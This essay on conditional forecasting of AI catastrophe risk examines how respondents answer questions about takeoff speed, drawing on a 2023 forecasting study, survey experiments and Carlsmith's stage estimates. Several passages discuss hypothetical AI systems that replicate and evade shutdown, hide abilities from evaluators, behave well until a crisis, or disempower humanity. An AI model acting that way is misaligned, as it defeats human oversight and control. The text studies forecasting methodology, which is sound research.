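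How much backtracking changes the answer depends on why a person thinks takeoff might be slow. On the forum of the 2023 study, a skeptic called Kim argued that an AI that could do research as well as a human, at about the same cost, need not speed up progress, because companies such as Google could already afford many more researchers and chose not to hire them. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that good researchers are hard to find and train, and that AI models would be far cheaper to run than people. If takeoff were slow for Kim's reason, we would learn something about the cost of research but little about alignment, so the two readings would give nearly the same answer. The answers would differ much more for someone who believes that only a strict international treaty could slow takeoff.

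The cause of a slow takeoff also matters on the all-else-equal reading. A treaty, a chip shortage or a run of failed research projects could each make takeoff slow, but with different side effects. For example, a treaty might bring inspectors into AI companies, while a chip shortage would not. Nobody can set takeoff speed directly, so an exact all-else-equal question would have to specify what slows it.

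### How the 2023 participants answered

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the probability of an existential catastrophe "conditional on" some event happening by 2030. They acknowledge that this wording allows both readings. They believe most people gave all-things-considered answers, judging from the participants' written reasons and discussions, but they did not ask directly.

The conditional forecasts are therefore weak evidence of whether participants thought the events themselves would be good or bad. The paper's example is AI regulations passed by the US government, which might reduce the risk but might also be a sign that AI had developed in alarming ways. A forecaster could be more worried after the regulations passed without thinking that they do any harm.

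The question about replication and shutdown produced an extreme case. Ume, a concerned participant, would lower their risk estimate from 60% to 3% if evaluators found that an AI could replicate itself and evade shutdown. Ume doubted that anyone would dare to test a dangerous system in an open enough environment, or that a misaligned system clever enough to pass would reveal its abilities. A positive result would therefore most likely mean that the system was aligned and had cooperated with the test. This backtracking is reasonable given Ume's assumptions, but Ume presumably does not believe that giving an AI the ability to evade shutdown would reduce the risk that much.

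James, a skeptic, expected the same result to make people work harder on alignment and guardrails. Riley, from the concerned group, thought it would make an adequate policy response more likely but also mean that dangerous AI was closer, and did not know how these would balance out. A policy response provoked by the finding belongs in the estimate under either reading, but the inference that dangerous AI is closer belongs only under the all-things-considered reading.

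The two readings are easiest to tell apart in the answers to a question about whether, by 2070, the world's economic output in some year would be more than 15% above its previous peak. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. For the concerned group, it was the most informative question in the study, at 8.93% of maximum VOI. Yet if such growth occurred, ten participants would raise their risk estimates, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged.

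Both groups were split on whether the growth would make them more or less worried. Among the concerned participants, five would become more worried and six less. Among the skeptics, five would become more worried, two less, and four would not change. This split isn't visible in the medians. The concerned group's median estimate was 26% with the growth and about 20% without it, which looks like mild agreement that growth is a bad sign.

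Vincent and Stella, both from the concerned group, were far apart.

| | Vincent | Stella |
|---|---|---|
| P(growth above 15%) | 35% | 52% |
| P(U) if it happens | 60% | 1% |
| P(U) if it does not | 13.9% | 19.8% |
| Overall P(U) implied by these answers | 30% | 10% |

Vincent thought that economically useful AI and catastrophically dangerous AI would have much in common, so very fast growth would be evidence that AI had become powerful. Stella took it as evidence that people could control powerful AI. The rules for settling the question excluded output from AI that humans did not control, so growth would count only if people had learned to control AI capable of producing it. Stella thought a catastrophe would then be unlikely, because it would require their control methods to fail on a later, more powerful system and the earlier systems to be unable to help.

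Stella and Vincent both seem to read the question as asking for their estimate all things considered. Their answers of 1% and 60% differ because they take the growth to be evidence of different things. That difference depends partly on a detail in the rules that Vincent's explanation does not mention. They might still agree about the danger of AI. For example, both might put the risk at 1% if people can control powerful AI and 65% if they cannot. Stella would then answer 1% if she thought the growth guaranteed control, and Vincent would answer 60% if he thought it left only about an 8% chance of control.

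Xander would go down to perhaps 25%, because if humanity had survived a year of such growth, AI far beyond human ability had probably arrived without killing everyone that year. The skeptic Flint expected extinction, if it came at all, to come from serious misalignment, and saw hardly any connection between that and growth. Such growth might, however, indicate that AI had gained influence before people had developed adequate controls.

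None of these answers shows whether growth itself makes a catastrophe more likely. To find out, we would have to change the growth rate while holding the power and controllability of AI fixed, and it is hard to imagine what would then produce the growth.

### What people have said about slow takeoff

The growth question is closely related to takeoff speed. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, so a slow takeoff would almost certainly include a year of growth above 15%. Even this "slow" takeoff would transform the economy faster than anything in history. Vincent, Stella and Xander's answers about such growth are therefore partly answers about a slow takeoff, but the growth could also follow a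 fast takeoff that people survived.

Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated the subject with him in 2021, expected a more abrupt change. Yudkowsky doubted that AI would transform the economy before it became dangerous, partly because regulation and slow-moving institutions would limit its use. Ordinary growth figures would not reassure someone with that view. Vincent held a milder version of the view. He thought growth might stay gradual even as AI approached very dangerous abilities.

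Christiano also did not think that a slow takeoff would be safe. *What failure looks like*, his 2019 essay, describes a gradual catastrophe. People rely more and more on AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, and slowly lose the ability to correct them. Some systems may also learn to seek influence, behaving well until a crisis in which many of them fail together. He more recently put the risk at about 50% for a world that builds AI as fast and as easily as it can. This is close to an all-else-equal estimate, because the condition changes how people behave and presumably leaves the technical problem the same. But the condition is about how cautious developers are, which is only one influence on takeoff speed.

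Stella summarized the opposite case when the researchers asked for the skeptics' best arguments. Most stories of AI killing everyone assume that one system is much smarter than any other agent, including other AIs. If progress is very continuous, many systems will be nearly as capable as the best one. Some of them will have an interest in stopping it from breaking into military computers, for example, and a large community of AIs with different interests might prefer to uphold existing institutions. This is a claim about what continuous progress would cause, so it should lower the risk estimate on both readings. The argument assumes that the AIs' interests differ enough to keep them from combining against people.

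In the 2023 study, the question closest to takeoff speed was whether the computing power needed to match the best performance on a leading benchmark would fall to a hundredth of its previous level within a single month before 2031. Nearly all participants considered this a bad sign. The median concerned participant's estimate of U was 32% if it happened and 23% if it did not, and the median skeptic's was 0.3% and 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues report that both groups tended to treat such a jump as a sign that AI could improve itself, so the estimates given a jump also reflect whatever else that ability would imply. A "no" answer does not imply a slow takeoff, since it rules out only one kind of sudden jump before 2031.

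In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts more directly about speed, and their median risk estimate was eight points higher for rapid progress up to 2030 than for slow progress. At least three things could explain the difference. Rapid progress leaves less time to prepare. It also means more years with very capable AI before 2100, even if the later takeoff is gradual. And it might lead experts to change their views of the technology or the people building it. The survey does not separate these explanations, so it does not isolate the effect of takeoff speed.

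### Which reading to use

Forecasters should normally give the all-things-considered answer. If takeoff turns out to be slow and Nadia learns nothing else, her estimate should be 0.34. This is also the only kind of answer that observations can test directly, since nobody can observe the world in which takeoff was slow and everything in the background stayed the same. However, she would usually also learn something about why takeoff was slow. If she knew the only reason was a treaty that rationed computer chips, she would have little reason to think alignment easier than before, and her estimate should be close to 0.46.

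The all-else-equal estimates are the relevant ones for a government deciding whether to slow takeoff. Suppose a treaty would raise the probability of a slow takeoff from 0.5 to 0.8 and have no other effects. By Nadia's all-else-equal estimates, it would reduce the risk by 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06. A minister who used her all-things-considered estimates would calculate a reduction of 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.13, more than twice as much. That figure wrongly includes the benefit of easier alignment, which the treaty would not bring about.

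Philosophers dispute whether good decisions always require this kind of causal reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think they do because of Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in which your choice is evidence about something it cannot influence. Their opponents think you should choose the act that would be the best news. The treaty is an easier case because a government that already knows why it is signing learns little about alignment from its own signature, so both sides would probably use something close to the smaller figure.

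Explaining a disagreement is harder, because the right reading depends on what one wants to explain. Suppose Ines and Karl share all of Nadia's conditional estimates, but Ines gives slow takeoff a probability of 0.2 and Karl gives it 0.8. Their overall risk estimates are then 0.69 and 0.43. On the all-things-considered reading, takeoff speed accounts for the entire gap of 0.26, and they would agree completely if they learned the speed.

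But their different expectations about speed also lead them to different views of alignment. Ines thinks there is a 0.72 chance that alignment is hard, and Karl thinks there is a 0.48 chance. All else equal, the effects of speed account for only 0.12 of the gap between their risk estimates, and alignment difficulty accounts for the remaining 0.14. Both therefore help explain why Ines is more worried.

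The distinction also affects what Ines and Karl should investigate. If they learned how hard alignment is before learning anything about takeoff, the gap would shrink to about 0.1 whatever the answer was. Takeoff speed is the better crux for them, but researchers can start experiments on alignment years before anyone can observe a takeoff.

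## Why respondents do not hold their other beliefs fixed

Nadia, Ines and Karl are invented, so we know exactly how their beliefs fit together. A real respondent who says "20% if takeoff is slow" has seldom worked out which of their other beliefs changed in reaching that number. Those beliefs might change for at least five reasons, and an interviewer can often tell from the respondent's explanation which of them applies.

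### The condition is evidence about something else

Political scientists have run into this problem in surveys about war. To find out whether people are less willing to attack a country because it is a democracy, researchers describe an imaginary country, tell a random half of their respondents that it is a democracy and the other half that it is not, and compare the answers. The comparison is fair only if both halves imagine countries that are otherwise alike. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call this requirement information equivalence, which means that a respondent would form the same beliefs about the background whichever version of the question they read.

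A July 2015 survey experiment tested this on 3,080 Americans recruited online. Everyone read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months and had refused all requests to stop. The basic version added only whether the country was a democracy. Respondents said whether they would support using force, then answered questions about ten features of the country, such as its region, wealth, religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that respondents would not treat these features as results of democracy.

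The two halves' answers differed by a statistically significant amount on all ten features. People who had read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country that was allied with the United States and had no large oil reserves, although the text mentioned none of this. Respondents who were also told to think of the situation in general terms drew much the same conclusions as everyone else. In another of the experiments, people who read that their employer subsidized childcare also changed every other belief about the firm that the researchers asked about.

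Dafoe and colleagues explain these results by supposing that people know roughly which features go together in the real world and revise their beliefs accordingly. On this account, respondents hold a background belief fixed only if they think it is unrelated to the condition. Most of the American respondents made similar inferences because Americans have seen plenty of democracies. Forecasters have to rely on their own theories about AI takeoff, since nobody has seen one. Two of them may therefore revise the same belief in opposite directions, as Vincent and Stella did when they supposed very fast economic growth. The average belief could then stay the same even if every forecaster changed theirs.

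In one clear example, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to suppose that by 2030 there would be a capable language model that never describes violence, whatever the user types. The median concerned participant's risk estimate would fall from 25% to 8%. Violent text is unlikely to cause extinction, but the question also required robust theoretical reasoning showing that the model would never produce any. Several participants said this would mean researchers had come to understand language models much better, so their answers mostly measure how much they think that understanding would reduce the risk.

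Changes in background beliefs do not always distort the main answer. When Dafoe and colleagues rewrote the story about the nuclear country to prevent most of the unwanted inferences, describing the country as a democracy reduced support for war slightly more than it had in the basic version, so the original conclusion still held. An interviewer should suspect that a respondent has changed other beliefs when the respondent explains what the condition "would mean" or "would show", and then names something that the condition could not have caused.

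### Respondents imagine different events

A respondent can also change the condition by filling in details that the question leaves out. The best convergent crux in the 2023 study was whether evaluators will find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Respondents filled in very different details when they answered it. Kim and Gus are skeptics, and Ume belongs to the concerned group.

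| | Kim | Gus | Ume |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(U) now | 0.02% | 0.5% | 60% |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.1% | 3.5% | 6% |
| P(U) if yes | 5% | 5% | 3% |

Kim and Ume are almost 60 percentage points apart now and would be two points apart after a "yes", with the skeptic slightly more worried. But the test might not settle their disagreement, because they are imagining different events. Ume imagines an aligned system that cooperates with its testers, while Kim imagines something like a computer virus with general intelligence, which spreads undetected and pursues a hidden goal. If evaluators announced a "yes" and published the details, at least one of the two respondents would probably find that it was not the event they had imagined, and might give a very different number.

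Other participants had less dramatic events in mind. James thought a model might pass "only barely", and noted that the question did not require it to harm anyone or to exist outside the test. Blake thought the question was largely about whether evaluators could pressure a model into behaviour they would call misaligned. Zoe, from the concerned group, would be a bit less worried after a "yes", because it would show that people were evaluating AI well enough to discover such behaviour. Besides Ume, one concerned participant would lower their estimate by a large amount, from 25% to 17%, while five would raise theirs by 5 to 20 points.

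Alex Lawsen, who commented on a draft of the study, pointed out that expectations about AI affect how people imagine an event. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous will imagine serious versions of it, while someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely will expect a harmless version that meets the definition only technically. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 1% after a harmless version and 40% after a serious one. The first thinks that 95% of the ways the event could happen are harmless, and so answers 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 3%. The second thinks that only 25% are harmless, and so answers about 30%. They seem to disagree about how dangerous the event is, although they would give the same answer if they knew which version had happened.

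The study's participants did not all follow Lawsen's pattern. Ume was among the most worried and imagined a harmless "yes", while Kim was among the least worried and imagined a frightening one. So an interviewer can't guess what someone has in mind from their overall estimate. Better definitions would help, but Dafoe and colleagues think it is generally impossible to stop respondents from filling in missing details in their own way. Respondents often say when these details matter. Wesley, from the concerned group, said their forecast varied massively with what "resist shutdown" required, and Kim's answer depended on how real the result was. Asking people to describe the event before they give a number would reveal many of these differences.

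### The condition contradicts the respondent's model

People usually estimate a risk with a model of how the world works, even if it is only a rough story. If they suppose something very unlikely under that model, they have reason to doubt the model. They may build a new one on the spot, which changes many beliefs at once, or they may keep using the old one.

The best-known example of the second mistake is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, and six stages with a 50% chance each multiply to 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used Silver's article to illustrate an error he thinks is common when people break an event into stages and multiply. As *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes him, the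 main problem is that people judge the later stages without supposing that the earlier ones succeeded. He suspected that Silver had judged the spring primaries using his August view of Trump, instead of the view he would have after watching Trump survive the earlier stages.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate is 90% likely to be a passing fad, with a 20% chance of surviving each of four stages, and 10% likely to be a serious contender, with a 90% chance of surviving each. The chance of surviving the first stage is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 27%. If the forecaster used 27% for every stage, the chance of surviving all four would come out at 0.5%. But a candidate who survives the first stage is more likely to be a serious contender, so the chance of surviving the next stage rises to 43%, then to 68% at the third and 84% at the fourth. The correct chance of surviving all four is 6.7%, more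 than twelve times as high.

People also hesitate to give the high probabilities that the later stages call for. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that by late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination, which might correspond to an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Either figure would have sounded overconfident from a forecaster, but someone who refuses to use such figures can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

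The same dispute arose over one of the most widely read estimates of AI risk. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, broke the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had occurred.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI that plans and acts on its own becomes feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
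| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| They end up permanently disempowering humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is about 5%. Soares (2021), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that number much too low. It is hard to get a much higher number from six steps without sounding very sure of oneself, since even a 90% probability for every step gives only 53%. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that estimates of AI takeover made this way are systematically too low, and reports about 75% confidence that its claims are largely correct.

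In Carlsmith's defence, the multiplication rule is a theorem, and he did ask for the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Any error must come from his numbers, for example from not imagining vividly enough a world in which the first four steps have already happened, or from leaving out other routes to catastrophe. Within about a year he raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, which summarizes his report. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* ends by advising readers against this style of reasoning. Following that advice would rule out conditional trees, and it would be difficult for an event with no track record, since breaking such an event into parts is one of the few ways to think about it carefully.

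One skeptic in the 2023 study answered Carlsmith's series of questions and got a result about a hundred times smaller than their direct estimate of 0.2%. Underrating each of the six steps by a factor of a little more than two would be enough to produce that difference. But the direct estimate may have been wrong too. The skeptic admitted keeping it high because the date was so far away, because they disliked forecasting 0%, and because a long string of decimals seemed unjustified. They then lowered it to 0.1%, still about fifty times the result from Carlsmith's questions.

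A question about takeoff speed can still be difficult even though it asks for only one supposition. Someone who thinks progress is always gradual has to say what would happen after a fast takeoff, in a world where their main idea about progress was wrong. Interviewers can recognize this difficulty when a respondent gives a reason that the condition has already ruled out. For example, a respondent asked to suppose that an AI has evaded shutdown might say there is little danger because its developers would switch it off.

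### One outlook produces many answers

Some beliefs change together because they come from the same general outlook. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that many of their participants' disagreements about AI came partly from deeper differences, such as which kinds of evidence they considered reliable. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. Blake compared the fears about AI to earlier warnings about overpopulation, Halley's Comet and the millennium bug, and said that "reality usually overwhelms theory". The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived. They thought AI would change the world so much that past rates of change were a poor guide, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

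Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would survive alongside something smarter than they are.

Teshi, from the concerned group, said that skeptics list the events needed for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the events needed for humanity to survive. If each list has four independent events, each with a 50% chance, the skeptics' method gives a 6% risk of extinction and the concerned group's gives 94%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that listing many ways for something to happen can make it look too likely, just as listing many requirements can make it look too unlikely.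 Three skeptics named the long chain of events needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the concerned group.

People's outlooks can affect their answers to a conditional question even when they agree on how likely the condition is. The median member of each group gave a 5% chance that by 2030 most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem would accept a theoretical solution to it. If that happened, the median concerned participant's estimate of AI risk would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would stay at 0.1%. The difference probably depends partly on trust in theory and partly on trust in the experts who would decide whether the problem had been solved, since the concerned group was to choose them.

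Omar, an invented skeptic, is 95% sure that large changes are gradual. If they are, he gives a fast takeoff a probability of 0.02 and U a probability of 0.001. If they are not, he gives 0.5 and 0.2. He also thinks that, in either case, the speed of takeoff does not affect the probability of U. His overall risk estimate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1.1%. When he supposes a fast takeoff, his confidence that large changes are gradual falls to 43%, and his risk estimate rises about tenfold, to 11.4%. The entire increase comes from his lower confidence that large changes are gradual.

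The 2023 study provides some evidence of a common source. Across all 22 participants, estimates of U correlated at 0.72 with estimates of the probability of very fast economic growth, although participants were split on whether such growth would be a good or a bad sign. A difference in outlook could explain both estimates. However, the researchers had selected two groups with opposite views on U, so any belief on which the groups differed would correlate with U.

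Some readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doubted that the two groups' differing trust in theory reflected a difference in outlook. One pointed out that the concerned group might trust long arguments only about AI, which could be special pleading for an idea they were attached to. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, while those who expect no break can point to the past. The first reader agreed but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are still usually wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to test whether the same people divide the same way in other debates. They also noticed that the skeptics tended to spend longer on each question and meet more deadlines, so personality may play a part.

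If a respondent's answers come from a general outlook, the respondent will give the same reason for many of them. A skeptic asked about robots, new weapons and takeoff may say each time that things take longer than people expect. The interviewer should then ask whether the condition would make the skeptic doubt that general rule or whether the skeptic would treat it as an exception.

### The headline estimate acts as an anchor

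Respondents may not consult their other beliefs at all. Someone who has already put the overall risk at 35% can answer a conditional question by adjusting that number slightly. Xander, from the concerned group, explained an answer about replication and shutdown as a baseline of 35% "plus 10% for shorter timelines". Rosenberg and colleagues do not discuss whether this is anchoring. The same explanation would also fit if Xander had thought carefully about shorter timelines and concluded that they would add ten points. In that case, Xander followed the all-else-equal reading, at least for that part of the answer.

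Starting numbers influence people's estimates, even when the numbers are obviously irrelevant. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

People also tend to move too little from a reasonable starting point. In a typical experiment that Ward Edwards described in 1968, a bag contains either 70% red chips and 30% blue ones, or the reverse, with equal probability. Someone draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. The probability that the bag is mostly red is then 97%, but most people estimate between 70% and 80%. The experiment is evidence of anchoring in conditional forecasts only by analogy, because these people were reacting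 to evidence they had seen, which is easier than supposing something for the sake of argument.

The skeptics' answers in 2023 are consistent with respondents not holding their other beliefs fixed. The researchers asked about 37 events, including wars, cyberattacks and AI systems that kill many people. For 31 of them, the median skeptic's risk estimate if the event happened was between 0.05% and 0.32%, not far from the initial median of 0.10%. But the skeptics may sincerely have thought that most of these events had little to do with extinction.

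If respondents do fit their conditional answers to a headline estimate, it matters how they got that estimate. One skeptic doubled theirs because most other participants had given higher numbers. Another had been debating how many zeros to put after the decimal point, and removed one with what they called "very little in the way of logic". A conditional answer fitted to such a number would be arbitrary too. It could also imply beliefs that the respondent doesn't hold. For example, a skeptic who stays at 0.1% after supposing a fast takeoff may have to believe that governments would react much faster than the skeptic usually claims.

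Answers to other questions can also change the overall estimate. A different skeptic lowered theirs from 1.5% to 1% to match calculations they had done for another question. Anchoring is more likely when a respondent mentions the overall estimate first and adjusts it by a round number, especially if they make a similar adjustment for very different conditions. If an interviewer asks what would happen in the supposed world and gets only a number relative to the baseline, they have probably learned little about the respondent's other beliefs.

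### Should respondents hold their beliefs fixed?

A consistent reasoner would make most of these revisions. Nadia was right to revise her view of alignment when she supposed a slow takeoff. The Americans who pictured a rich ally when they read "democracy" drew sensible conclusions from what they knew. Omar is right to doubt his outlook when he supposes something that his outlook makes very unlikely.

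Respondents may also be unable to hold everything else fixed. Dafoe and colleagues warn that the more background details a survey specifies, the more likely it is to describe something respondents find implausible. Their example is a western European democracy that uses sharia law in criminal trials. Respondents would find it similarly hard to imagine a twenty-year takeoff in which one company's AI overtakes the rest of the world in a week.

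Such combinations make the all-else-equal answer undefined. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that automated AI research must lead to explosive progress, which would rule out a slow takeoff. Under the other hypotheses, which have a combined probability of 0.7, they put the risk in a slow takeoff at 0.2. On the all-things-considered reading, the answer is 0.2, because supposing a slow takeoff eliminates the explosive hypothesis. On the all-else-equal reading, the explosive hypothesis keeps its 0.3, so the forecaster also needs a risk estimate for a slow takeoff in a world where takeoff can't be slow. That estimate is meaningless, but the answer depends on it. The other hypotheses contribute 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the meaningless estimate could add anything from 0 to 0.3, so the answer could be anywhere between 0.14 and 0.44.

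Someone who supposes a fast takeoff but still reasons as if it were slow has made a mistake on either reading, and so has someone who adds ten points out of habit. Two people who imagine different versions of an event may each be consistent, but we still learn little about what they disagree on by comparing their answers. A researcher therefore can't assume that respondents gave all-things-considered answers just because it would be sensible to do so.

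### How much of a disagreement takeoff speed explains

These problems affect any claim that takeoff speed accounts for some percentage of a disagreement. Another respondent, Lena, agrees with Omar about everything except the general outlook. She is only 30% sure that large changes are gradual. The table gives each person's all-things-considered answers.

| | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that large changes are gradual | 0.95 | 0.30 |
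| P(fast) | 0.044 | 0.356 |
| P(U\|fast) | 0.114 | 0.197 |
| P(U\|slow) | 0.006 | 0.109 |
| P(U) | 0.011 | 0.140 |

Both think takeoff speed has no effect on the danger, and their whole disagreement comes from the outlook. Yet the decomposition used for the pessimist and the optimist attributes about 24% of the gap to takeoff speed. Their overall estimates differ by 0.129, and their probabilities of a fast takeoff differ by 0.312. On average, their estimates of the danger are 0.098 higher given a fast takeoff than given a slow one, so the decomposition attributes 0.312 × 0.098 = 0.03 of the gap to speed. This is only the part of the disagreement about outlook that shows up in their expectations about takeoff.

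The figure is still useful for some purposes. If Omar and Lena learned how fast takeoff would be, the gap between them would shrink to 0.08 or 0.10, because the speed would be evidence about which outlook is right. But the figure would mislead a funder who wanted to know why they disagree. The funder could do better by paying for research on how often technologies have changed the world abruptly.

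Anchoring has the opposite effect, making takeoff speed look less important. The pessimist considered a fast takeoff 0.30 more dangerous than a slow one, and the optimist 0.25. If both had stayed too close to their overall estimates and reported only half of those differences, the share due to takeoff speed would have been about 10% instead of 19%. If they had imagined different kinds of fast takeoff, some of the remaining gap would not be a disagreement about the danger. The 19% could therefore be too high or too low, and their answers would not show which.

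## Question designs that hold the rest fixed, or show that it has moved

A researcher can reduce this uncertainty by asking a better question. The options range from adding one sentence to the question to taking many hours of a respondent's time. The quicker ones mostly try to control what respondents imagine, while the longer ones let them imagine what they like and record which beliefs changed.

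### Saying which reading you want

The easiest option is to tell respondents which reading you intend. For an all-things-considered answer, the question could be "Suppose you learn that takeoff will be slow, and learn nothing else. Revise any other belief that this would change. What is your estimate of the risk?"

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example of what can happen without such wording. An employee of the company, which sells an AI forecaster, asked the language model Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI disaster causing more than a billion dollars of damage. The model gave 62% if the United States passed a pause on training the most advanced AI by the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. It put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, and its reasoning was that such an unlikely law would probably follow some great shock. A policymaker who overlooked that reasoning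 might conclude that a pause makes disaster about eight times as likely.

FutureSearch now tells its forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to treat each choice as a separate hypothetical in which everyone else reacts realistically. The company says this works when a specific person is deciding, has supplied the context, will decide soon and cannot easily undo the choice. Its evidence is mainly its own reading of the forecaster's reasoning. Grants usually meet all four conditions, but takeoff speed does not, because nobody chooses it. FutureSearch acknowledges that it did not fix the example about the pause.

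People may not follow such instructions either. In the earlier survey about a country building a nuclear bomb, telling respondents to think in general terms made little difference. An explicit request to hold other beliefs fixed might work better, but respondents can follow it only if they notice which beliefs are changing.

It also helps to ask people for their new estimate instead of how much their estimate would change. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people who are asked how a piece of information changed their attitude often report the attitude itself. Asking what their attitude would have been without the information greatly reduced this bias. The benefit may be smaller for someone asked to suppose a slow takeoff, because the people in the study already had the information and did not have to imagine it.

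### Describing the slow-takeoff world

A longer question can describe the imagined world, so respondents have fewer details to fill in. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 to economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, it can write a prize-worthy book and negotiate the contract, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person.

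Respondents who read these descriptions are less likely to mean different things by "rapid". But the scenarios cover only what AI can do. Respondents had to judge for themselves how regulation and social norms would affect its use, so their beliefs about institutions could still vary from one scenario to another.

Political scientists have measured how well adding detail to a question holds respondents' other beliefs fixed. In one version of the nuclear survey, Dafoe and colleagues specified the country's military strength, trade and alliances. Respondents who read "democracy" still pictured a different region, religion and level of wealth from those who read "not a democracy". Their beliefs about trade and alliances differed too, though by less than when the survey left these details out.

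Extra details can make the problem worse. Dafoe and colleagues point out that if the story were set in the Middle East, "democracy" would become a stronger sign that the country was not mainly Muslim. Similarly, if a question about slow takeoff rules out treaties and chip shortages, respondents will have to attribute the slow pace to the technology itself, and a slow pace with that cause is stronger evidence about alignment. If the question also says that alignment research has made no progress, it removes one of the main effects of having more time.

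Dafoe and colleagues had more success with a story in which something close to chance determined whether the country was a democracy. An officer shot the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president died and the army took over, and in the other the president recovered and the democracy survived. Where a bullet hits has little to do with a country's religion or oil reserves. This "embedded natural experiment" reduced the differences in background beliefs far more than the added details did, even for beliefs about trade and alliances.

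It did not always remove them completely. The childcare experiment used a lottery for places at an employer's day-care centre, but winners and losers still viewed the firm differently. The story did not state the odds, so winners may have assumed that the firm offered many places.

A researcher could write a similar story about takeoff. Suppose AI reaches human level in 2035, and a month later an earthquake either destroys or narrowly misses the factories that make most advanced chips. The earthquake is not evidence about how hard alignment is, so any difference between a respondent's risk estimates for the two cases should come from the earthquake's effects.

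However, those estimates would apply only to a takeoff slowed by a chip shortage, which might also cause conflict over the remaining chips. The earthquake might delay AI by only two years, when the question requires a ten-year delay. Dafoe and colleagues had a similar difficulty, since they could not think of a plausible accident that would separate a democracy like Belgium from a dictatorship like Egypt. They recommend using several stories. When they reversed theirs, so that killing a dictator led to democracy, the estimated effect was similar.

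### Asking for both branches and the beliefs behind them

Asking for both P(U|slow) and P(U|fast), rather than calculating one from the other, requires one more answer but can reveal mistakes. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly Hickman (2025) describes an expert who first puts U at 10%. After the expert considers both the case where a related event happens and the case where it doesn't, their answers imply 13%. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to correct contradictions, but Hickman and her collaborator Rajashree Agrawal treat such discrepancies as information, because they show that thinking about the event changed the expert's mind.

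Karger and colleagues asked for an overall forecast, a forecast for each scenario and the probability of each scenario. This let them compare disagreement about the pace of AI progress with disagreement about its consequences. They found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from disagreement about consequences, contrary to the view that pace is the main source. Separating pace from consequences is the same as separating weights from conditional risks, so it has the same weakness. For example, two economists who expect different growth after rapid progress may be disagreeing about regulation.

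The same format works for questions without a yes-or-no answer. Metaculus lets forecasters give a range of numbers or dates for each branch. For example, they can estimate when people will reach Mars if SpaceX reaches orbit and when they will if it does not. A researcher could likewise ask when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future under slow takeoff and under fast takeoff.

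Without answers for both branches, researchers have to make strong assumptions. Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) compares the odds of a Democratic win in an election with the odds that a candidate called Platner would drop out, and estimates that Platner was reducing the Democrats' chance of winning by about ten points. If news raises the chance of Platner dropping out by 30 points and the Democrats' chance of winning by three, the implied difference is 3/30, or ten points. This is correct only if the news did not affect the Democrats' chances in any other way. Trading on the two conditional outcomes directly would avoid that assumption.

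Even two honest conditional answers do not show which other beliefs changed. To find out, the interviewer can ask how probable each background belief is, overall and under each branch, which takes three extra answers per belief. Nadia, the invented forecaster from earlier, would put the probability that alignment is hard at 0.6 overall, 0.4 if takeoff is slow and 0.8 if it is fast.

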